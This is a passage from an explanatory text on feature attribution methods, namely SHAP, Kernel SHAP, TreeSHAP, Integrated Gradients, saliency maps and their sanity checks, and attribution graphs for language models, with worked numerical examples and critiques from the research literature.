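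| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The starting value and the two averages add up to the model's output: 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.9.

For *M* components, the general formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of components that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the components in *S* are present. The first bracket is the fraction of the *M*! orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three components, this fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 when *S* contains both of the others.

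The same numbers come from separating what each component adds alone from what the components add only in combination. Income alone adds 0.2 and the payment record alone adds 0.1, but the two together add 0.8, so 0.5 depends on having both. The Shapley value splits that 0.5 evenly, which gives 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 for income and 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 for the payment record. Any prediction can be broken down this way into amounts for single components, pairs, triples and so on, and the Shapley value divides each amount equally among the components it depends on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch how this decomposition also proves that no other rule satisfies Shapley's original conditions.

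LIME with an unlimited kernel width also gave 0.45 and 0.35, but the two methods agree only because the example has two components. For the digit detector with a shape spread across five patches, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the five values add up to the detector's output of 1. LIME gives each patch about 0.06.

### The properties that single out this division

Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP rests on three properties that they thought any attribution should have:

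- **Local accuracy.** The starting value plus all the attributions equals the model's output for this input. Other papers call this completeness. LIME does not guarantee it: in the loan example with equal weights, its starting value and coefficients add up to 0.775, not 0.9.
- **Missingness.** A component that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency.** Suppose the bank changes its model so that a steady income adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present. Then the attribution for income must not fall.

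Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley values have all three properties. They took this from a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two components with the same effect in every combination get the same attribution. They left symmetry out, arguing that consistency already implies it.

Van Batenburg (2025) showed in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that the three properties do not single out Shapley values, because a simpler method also satisfies them for every model. This method removes components in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. If income is always removed first, the output drops from 0.9 to 0.2, so income gets 0.7. Removing the payment record then lowers the output from 0.2 to 0.1, so the payment record gets 0.1. These add up to the total drop of 0.8. But the method can treat identical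 components differently. In van Batenburg's example, the output is 0 with neither component, 1 with either one and 3 with both, yet the component removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1.

Adding symmetry to the list of properties and tidying the other definitions corrects the theorem. But the correction invalidates Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that every method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. This matters little in practice, since few people would want credit to depend on an arbitrary ordering of the features.

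### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with different weights

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and found that a mask *z′* with |*z′*| of the *M* components present needs the weight

*π*(*z′*) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z′*|) × |*z′*| × (*M* − |*z′*|) ]

where C(*M*, |*z′*|) is the number of masks with that many components present. The complexity penalty has to be zero. The method is called Kernel SHAP.

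For the empty mask and the full mask, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the regression must match the model exactly at those two points. In the loan example, this fixes the starting value at 0.1 and makes the two attributions add up to 0.8. The other two masks each have weight 1/2. Matching the model exactly at those masks would require attributions of 0.2 for income and 0.1 for the payment record, which together fall 0.5 short of the required total. Least squares spreads the shortfall evenly, giving income 0.45 and the payment record 0.35, as before.

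Kernel SHAP gives a mask with only one component present the same weight as a mask with only one missing, and much less weight to those in between, whereas LIME weights masks by their closeness to the original input. With ten components, a mask with one present has a Kernel SHAP weight of 0.1, and a mask with five present has a weight of 0.0014, one seventieth as much. A Shapley value is local in that it explains the output for one input, but half of the evidence behind it concerns inputs that share few of that input's components.

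Kernel SHAP sets the complexity penalty to zero, which makes its explanations harder to read. It gives every component a number, whereas LIME stops at *K* components. A list of the five largest is short enough to read, but those five no longer add up to the prediction.

### The cost of exact values and what TreeSHAP saves

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^*M* subsets of the *M* components. Twenty components give about a million subsets, and thirty give about a billion. If the program handles absent components by averaging over 100 other cases, it must run the model 100 times for each subset. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation by this method generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

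Sampling makes the problem manageable. One approach draws random orders of arrival and averages each component's contributions across them. Kernel SHAP instead draws random masks and fits its regression to those. Lundberg and Lee found that this takes fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. Both methods give estimates that vary from run to run, as LIME's coefficients do, so the properties are guaranteed only for the exact values.

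TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed later, computes Shapley values for decision trees and forests without sampling. A forest's output is a sum or average over its trees, and Shapley values add up in the same way, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. Within a tree, whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. As TreeSHAP moves down the tree, it keeps a running total of how feature sets of each size would divide between the branches, so it can handle all the sets at once.

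The number of steps TreeSHAP takes grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves in each and *D* their depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this product is about 230,000. Checking every set of 50 features would mean checking 2⁵⁰ sets, or about a quadrillion. TreeSHAP's answer is exact, but only for one particular meaning of "absent", which the user still has to choose.

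### What stands in for an absent feature

The formula needs *v*(*S*), the output when only the features in *S* are present, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to replace it. None of the properties determines what to substitute, because they all assume *v* is already defined.

So far, "absent" in the loan example has meant no steady income and no clean record. Suppose absence means not knowing instead, so that the program fills the gap with values from other applicants. Say that 80% of applicants have a steady income and 50% have a clean record, independently of each other. The model and the applicant stay the same, but the sets now have these values:

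| Known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 |
| Steady income | 0.60 |
| Clean payment record | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The attributions become 0.115 for income and 0.275 for the payment record. Income had the larger attribution before and now has less than half that of the payment record, because most applicants have a steady income and having one hardly sets this applicant apart. Both divisions are correct, but the first compares her with someone who has neither advantage and the second with the average applicant.

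Because SHAP values compare a prediction with an average, the sign of a feature's attribution also doesn't show whether raising the feature raises the output. Reading it that way is the same mistake as with LIME's ranges. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a positive weight, an input with the value −1 gets a negative attribution, although raising the feature always raises the output. A feature at its mean gets an attribution of zero, whatever its weight.

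When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose, as with LIME, whether to draw the absent features independently of the known ones (independent replacement) or only from cases that match the known ones (conditional replacement). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then assumed independence to make the calculation easier. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the SHAP software often uses independent replacement by default. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

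An extreme case shows what is at stake. Imagine that half of a bank's past applicants had both a steady income and a home of their own, and the other half had neither. Model A returns 1 for anyone with a steady income and 0 for everyone else. Model B returns 1 only for people with both. The two models agree about every applicant the bank has ever seen. For an applicant with both, the average output is 0.5 and the actual output is 1, so there is 0.5 to divide:

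| | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, independent replacement | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model A, conditional replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B, independent replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B, conditional replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model A ignores home ownership, and independent replacement correctly gives that feature no credit. But to do this, it has to run the model on people with a steady income and no home, and the bank has no such applicants. Conditional replacement avoids those cases, but it gives home ownership half of the credit because knowing that someone owns a home is enough to infer a steady income.

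If the applicant is thinking of selling her home and keeping her job, the independent version gives her the right answer for both models. The conditional version would make the sale appear to matter to model A, though it doesn't. Someone who wants to know what information a feature carries about the model's output, directly or through other features, needs the conditional version. An auditor who finds a nonzero attribution for a protected characteristic such as sex therefore has to know which version produced it before concluding that the model uses that characteristic.

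TreeSHAP offers two ways to handle absent features. One fills them in from a reference data set, independently of the other features. The other follows both branches wherever the tree splits on an absent feature and weights each branch by the number of training cases that took it, which approximates conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey note that the results differ whenever features are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

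### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

Even with independent features and exact values, a SHAP score can differ sharply from what a reader would expect. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output |
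|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. Most people would conclude that feature 1 accounts for the prediction and feature 2 plays no part in it.

SHAP starts from 0.75, the average of the four outputs. Knowing only that feature 1 is 1 raises the average to 1, and knowing only that feature 2 is 1 raises it to 1.25, the mean of 1 and 1.5. When both are known, the output is 1. If feature 1 is revealed first, it adds 0.25 and feature 2 adds nothing. If feature 2 is revealed first, it adds 0.5 and feature 1 then subtracts 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 contributes (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0 and feature 2 contributes (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

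All of feature 2's credit comes from the two inputs in which feature 1 is 0, and neither resembles the input being explained. The correlation problem does not cause this, because independent and conditional replacement give the same averages here.

The exact zero in this example depends on carefully chosen numbers, but the misleading order does not. If the last output is 0 instead of −0.5, feature 1 scores −0.06 and feature 2 scores 0.19. The order reverses only if switching off feature 1 raises the output in one case and lowers it by more in the other. If switching it off moved the output in the same direction both times, feature 1's score could never be smaller in magnitude than feature 2's. Switching off a feature can have opposing effects in models with strong interactions, but not in models that simply add up each feature's separate contribution.

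Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that this fault extends beyond small, contrived tables. They first vary the outputs so that feature 1 always scores 0 while feature 2's score can be made arbitrarily large. They then construct continuous and smooth models with the same fault, and prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there are Boolean classifiers whose top-scoring feature is irrelevant. In a four-feature decision tree from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, features 1 and 2 together determine the output but both score 0, while the other two score −0.04 and −0.21. These results establish that the fault can occur in almost any family of models, but not how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

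### Relevant features and corrected scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define "irrelevant" using two questions about a prediction. An answer to "Why?" is a set of features that, held at their present values, guarantee the same prediction whatever values the other features take. An answer to "Why not something else?" is a set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed while the rest stayed fixed. Neither set may contain superfluous features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one answer to "Why?" and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Every relevant feature also belongs to at least one answer to "Why not something else?".

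An answer to "Why?" resembles an anchor, but its precision is exactly 100% over all possible inputs, not estimated from a sample. In the two-feature example, feature 1 alone is the only answer to both questions. Feature 1 is relevant but scores 0, while feature 2 is irrelevant but scores 0.25.

Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the fault to what SHAP averages, not to Shapley's formula, so their correction keeps the formula and replaces *v*. The new *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, *v* is 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 0 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

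However, the correction discards all information about how far the output moved. If the bank approves loans when the model's output is above 0.5, the applicant's approval needs both components, so each gets a corrected score of 0.5 and the difference between 0.45 and 0.35 disappears.

When a model outputs a number rather than a class, the user must also decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the two-feature example, suppose any output within 0.5 of the original is close enough. Then 1.5 counts as the same as 1, either feature alone guarantees the prediction, and each scores 0.5. Changing only the tolerance has given the irrelevant feature the same score as the other.

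Computation time is the greater obstacle. Calculating corrected scores is NP-hard, so in the worst case every known method becomes impractically slow as the input grows. This is true even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be calculated quickly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) gives a reason to think that redefining the scores will not avoid this problem. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers, so any score that is zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one must be at least as hard to calculate.

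A partial fix that takes less computation is to run the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model, which returns 1 when the original prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. In the two-feature example, this gives values of 0.5 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. All six trees came from an earlier paper about SHAP's failings, so the 43 doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary models. The fix also isn't guaranteed to work, because the modified model has only two outputs, and SHAP can misrank features for such models too.

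For larger models, a program called nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Since it cannot check every possible input, it counts a set of features as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and mostly reflects the top three features. Average overlap was 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers, 0.37 on one about adult incomes, 0.12 on a chemistry data set called clean1, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits.

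Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs' rankings. That fits the digits data well but is too strong for iris, although two random rankings of iris's four features would already overlap by more than 0.4. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because the programs are designed to estimate different quantities, and a sampled check of sufficiency may accept a set of features that a full check would reject. They also argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. That follows wherever researchers took a high score as proof that a feature determined a prediction, or a score of zero as proof that it didn't matter.

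### Averages over inputs and reasons for one output

SHAP has a straightforward defence against the counterexample. The method divides the difference between the average output, 0.75, and this output, 1, by scoring each feature on how much it changes the expected output, averaged over the orders. Feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other, so zero is its correct score. Feature 2 is associated with higher outputs, since the output averages 1.25 for inputs that have it and 0.25 for those that do not. The definition does not guarantee that the feature with the highest score is the one that keeps the output fixed.

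*Null importance* (2026) supports this reading more generally. The meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the choice of *v*, and a feature's average contribution over all sets differs from what the full model loses without it. Averages and sufficiency are still connected. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) derives a lower bound on a Shapley value from how close a set of features is to being both sufficient and necessary for the output. In the two-feature example, feature 1 is sufficient for the output, but knowing feature 2 alone still shifts the average by 0.5, so a bound of this kind can allow a score of zero.

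The defence is right about the definition, and some users do want to know what SHAP calculates. A buyer may ask why a model values one flat at 40,000 more than the average flat in the city. An analyst may ask which inputs raised this month's sales forecast above its usual level. Both want to divide a difference from an average into amounts that add up to it.

People who have to act on a single decision usually want to know what produced it and whether a change would alter it. A refused loan applicant, for example, asks what settled the refusal and what she could change to reverse it, and a doctor asks whether a flu prediction would stand if one doubtful symptom turned out to be wrong. An average over other people's data answers these questions only when the model behaves the same way across those people. In the two-feature example it doesn't. A user who took the zero to mean that feature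 1 was unimportant would expect changing it to have no effect, but the output would go from 1 to 1.5. If she changed feature 2 because it had the higher score, the output would stay at 1.

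## How attribution works inside deep networks and language models

LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs. Someone who has a network's weights can also calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, and can follow the calculation through the layers. This takes far fewer runs of the model, but they still have to decide what to compare a prediction with.

### The gradient and saturation

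The gradient that Baehrens and colleagues used, the list of partial derivatives of *f* at *x*, gives a linear surrogate for a small change *h*:

*f*(*x* + *h*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) · *h*ᵢ

For a very small change *h* in the input, the gradient gives the best linear surrogate, because it is the only one whose error shrinks faster than *h* as *h* approaches zero. For example, the gradient of *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 3 is 6. Increasing *x* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.61, close to the surrogate's 0.6, but increasing *x* by 1 raises it by 7, while the surrogate gives 6.

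The gradient also takes little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes every partial derivative in one backward pass through the layers. An image of 10,000 pixels needs one such pass, whereas removing the pixels one at a time would need 10,000 runs of the network.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed where the gradient goes wrong with a network of one input:

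*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. That is correct for small changes, since moving from 2 to 1.9 has no effect. But someone who used the gradient to explain why the output is 1 and not 0 would conclude that *x* did not contribute, although *x* is the only input.

This flattening, called saturation, is common in classifiers because a probability already close to 1 can hardly rise. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular variant, gives 2 × 0 = 0 here. LIME can fail in the same way. If all its altered inputs lie between 1.5 and 2.5, the output is always 1 and the fitted slope is 0.

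### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point at *α* is 2*α*. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives *x* an attribution of 1, which is the entire output.

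The method is complete, meaning that the attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is a sum of one term per feature, and integrating that rate along the path gives the total change. SHAP also divides this kind of difference among the features.

Completeness holds for any baseline, so it cannot help anyone choose one. Three baselines for the same network and the same input give three answers:

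| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Share of the path with slope 1 | Attribution to *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution of 1 also says nothing about small changes near *x* = 2, for which the gradient's 0 is the right answer. (Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing about behaviour near an input, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved.)

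A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the slope is 1 at two of them, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the total attribution with *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) and add points if the two disagree. This check can reveal errors in the approximation but not a poor choice of baseline, because every row of the table passes it.

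Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, an income limit of 1 and a property limit of 3, so the loan is 1. The baseline for both limits is 0. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to these values. The income limit is always the smaller one along that path, so only its gradient is nonzero and it gets the full 1. Shapley values give each limit 0.5, because neither raises the loan without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised a similar example, thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

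They did argue that Integrated Gradients was the natural choice among path methods, and supported this with a uniqueness theorem. As with SHAP, the original uniqueness claims had to be corrected. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples, and they give four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method once a baseline has been chosen.

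### Choosing a baseline for images and text

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should give a network output near zero and contain no signal. A near-zero output alone isn't enough. Tiny, carefully chosen changes can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from that picture would partly describe the microscope.

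With a black baseline, the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on them. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the map will leave the blackest fur blank. A white baseline would do the same to white fur. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, real cases from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Each changes what the attributions measure. A blurred copy, for example, still contains the cat's overall colour and shape, so the attributions describe only the detail.

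For text, the baseline is usually an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero itself represents a complete lack of importance.

### Saliency maps

A photograph has too many pixels to list their attributions as numbers, so programs display them as a picture called a saliency map. They combine the attributions for each pixel's three colour values into one number, often after dropping the signs, and draw larger values more brightly. On a photograph of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues' map highlighted a few small spots that looked like lesions. The edges of the lesions counted towards the network's diagnosis, and their interiors counted against it.

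Raw gradient maps look like scattered noise, so researchers invented many variants to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarse but smooth map. Other methods change the rules of backpropagation. Guided Backprop, for example, sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the layers, which produces crisp outlines of objects.

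Changing the rules has a cost that two small networks make plain:

- *f* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂))
- *g* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂))

Two networks that are wired differently can give the same output for every input. In one such pair, at *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1 with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to *x*₁ and −0.5 to *x*₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back layer by layer, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. DeepLIFT's attributions therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes.

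People still use the simple methods. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present a tool that gives developers of weather models gradient times input for a quick look and Integrated Gradients for a more accurate one. They applied it to forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020. The model's good temperature forecast depended mostly on the temperature nearby six hours earlier. For its poor rainfall forecast, earlier rainfall was not among the top ten inputs, and moisture and wind contributed little. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model was falling back on large-scale weather patterns.

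### The sanity checks of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a crisp map of a bird, which looks like evidence that the network recognised the bird, would also appear if the network had learned nothing. They mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier, along with small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers until no learned weights remained. After each stage, they drew a new map and compared it with the original. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that explains what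 a network has learned should give very different maps in both tests.

In the first test, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. An engineer using either guided method to find out why a network misclassifies birds would get nearly the same outline from the trained network as from one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries without using a network, produces very similar pictures.

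After several blocks of the network were randomised, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, and the old and new maps still scored as similar on measures that ignored signs. With signs included, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost at once. The bird remained visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input. For a digit on a black background, the product is zero wherever the picture is black, so the digit's shape survives even if the gradient is pure noise. Many displays discard the signs, which held the information about what the network had learned.

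### What later work confirmed and disputed

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, not only Guided Backprop, ignored the later layers. DeepLIFT was the exception. For the methods that pass back only positive values, they proved that this happens because each layer multiplies the values by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost every starting vector toward the same direction.

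An example with two pixels and an invented matrix shows how explanations for different classes can converge. Each layer keeps 60% of a pixel's value in place and moves 40% to the other pixel. An explanation of "cat" that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). An explanation of "dog" that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504) after the same three layers, so the two differ by only 0.008 at each pixel. In a real network, Sixt and colleagues found that one such method produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

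Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a typical test photograph contains one centred object. Even a random network may respond most to that object, so similar maps for trained and random networks don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the network. They made pictures of two objects together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. This shows that Guided Backprop can reflect training. It doesn't contradict the finding about later layers, because training on the new task could have changed the early layers too.

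Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures are. This favours noisy methods, because two patches of noise are never alike and so maps of pure noise get an excellent score. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever the layers above them do, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

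The choice of similarity measure greatly affects the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compared maps from a new method, SplitLRP, before and after randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. The maps were practically unchanged by rank correlation (about 1.00) but had changed considerably by SSIM (0.45 to 0.56). *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the layer-by-layer test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work.

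Randomising the whole network avoids the objection about intact lower layers. *GeoXplain* (2026) did this with Aurora, a large weather model, and the Integrated Gradients maps became nearly constant. It concludes that trustworthy attribution must pass such checks, but that passing them does not establish scientific validity. That seems right, because passing shows only that a method depends on the network's weights in some way, and its maps can still mislead.

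*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps that fail more charitably, as showing which information from the image the network uses in its decision rather than how much each pixel contributed. On this reading, Guided Backprop has some use, but its bright pixels don't explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Attribution for language models

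A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. To explain a whole answer, a user first has to turn it into a number, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that exact answer. A single run of the model is enough to compute this number.

Masking then takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 1,000 words takes 1,000 runs if the program removes one word at a time, and 499,500 runs if it removes every pair. A sample of 5,000 random masks covers 20 components fairly well, but it provides only five runs per word for a prompt of this length.

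Deleting words from a prompt can also change its meaning or leave a meaningless fragment. Without "not", "this drug is not safe for children" is still a fluent sentence but has the opposite meaning, so the program has replaced one piece of evidence with another. Deleting half the words at random might leave "drug not for". The model's output for such a fragment may reveal little about how it handles real prompts, as with the loan applicant whose employment history was impossible.

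Grouping words saves runs. If the 1,000 words form 50 sentences, a program can remove each sentence in turn, find the one that matters most, and then test its 20 words, for a total of 70 runs. The altered prompts also read more naturally. But if two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the program will score both at zero. Sampling random combinations of sentences would catch this, but it introduces random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many runs.

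Single scores have a further weakness with language, because the effect of one word often depends on another. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and returns 0.5 with neither "not" nor "bad", 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.7 with both. The Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". A reader would think that "bad" hardly mattered, yet removing it lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4. Scoring the combination separately is clearer, giving −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.7 for the pair.

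Interactions are hard to measure because there are so many combinations of words, and a thousand words form about 166 million triples. Methods for sparse interactions assume that only a few combinations matter, perhaps a hundred, and search for a short list that reproduces the model's outputs on random masks. Under that assumption, the number of runs needed grows roughly with the length of the list times the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a hundred effects among 166 million candidates, that is about 1,900 times a constant that depends on the method. The user can check the list by predicting the output for new masks. The predictions will be poor if the assumption is wrong, but good predictions only show that the list works for text with words missing.

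Gradient methods avoid masking, and the number of model runs they need does not depend on the number of words. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a translation system and found that the German "und" came mostly from "and", and "Morgen" mostly from "morning". The system was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points on each path from an empty baseline to the input. In a model that classified questions, they found that the word "charles" counted toward classifying a question as yes-or-no, evidently because of an accident in the training data. However, the method runs the model on embeddings between the baseline and a real word, which no prompt could contain.

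### Replacing parts of the network for one prompt

All these methods assign scores to the input. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have built a local surrogate for the steps between input and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

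A language model of this type has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers use artificial neurons to process the information at each token. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. They call these internal units "features", which are different from the input features of LIME or SHAP. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. The version for Haiku had 30 million internal features, with about 235 active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The version for a smaller 18-layer model had 10 million and an error of about 11.5%.

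Simply swapping these units in for the MLP layers gives a poor copy. In the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions. For a single prompt, the researchers can do better by building a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Replace the output of each MLP layer with the reconstruction from internal features.
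3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the reconstruction missed.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors at their recorded values.

The resulting model has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The gradient surrogate also matches the original model at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

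With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one internal feature on another is linear and equals the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw these effects as arrows in an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the internal features to the output. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph has a kind of completeness at every step. Graphs can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes them. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

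Lindsey and colleagues' first example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku answers with "Austin". In the attribution graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to internal features for Texas, and then from those features and "capital" to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

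The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence than the graph because they come from the model people actually use. However, the interventions push internal values well outside their normal range, much as masking produces text unlike normal language.

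### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small part of the model's computation. Anthropic acknowledges that this limit applies even to short, simple prompts.

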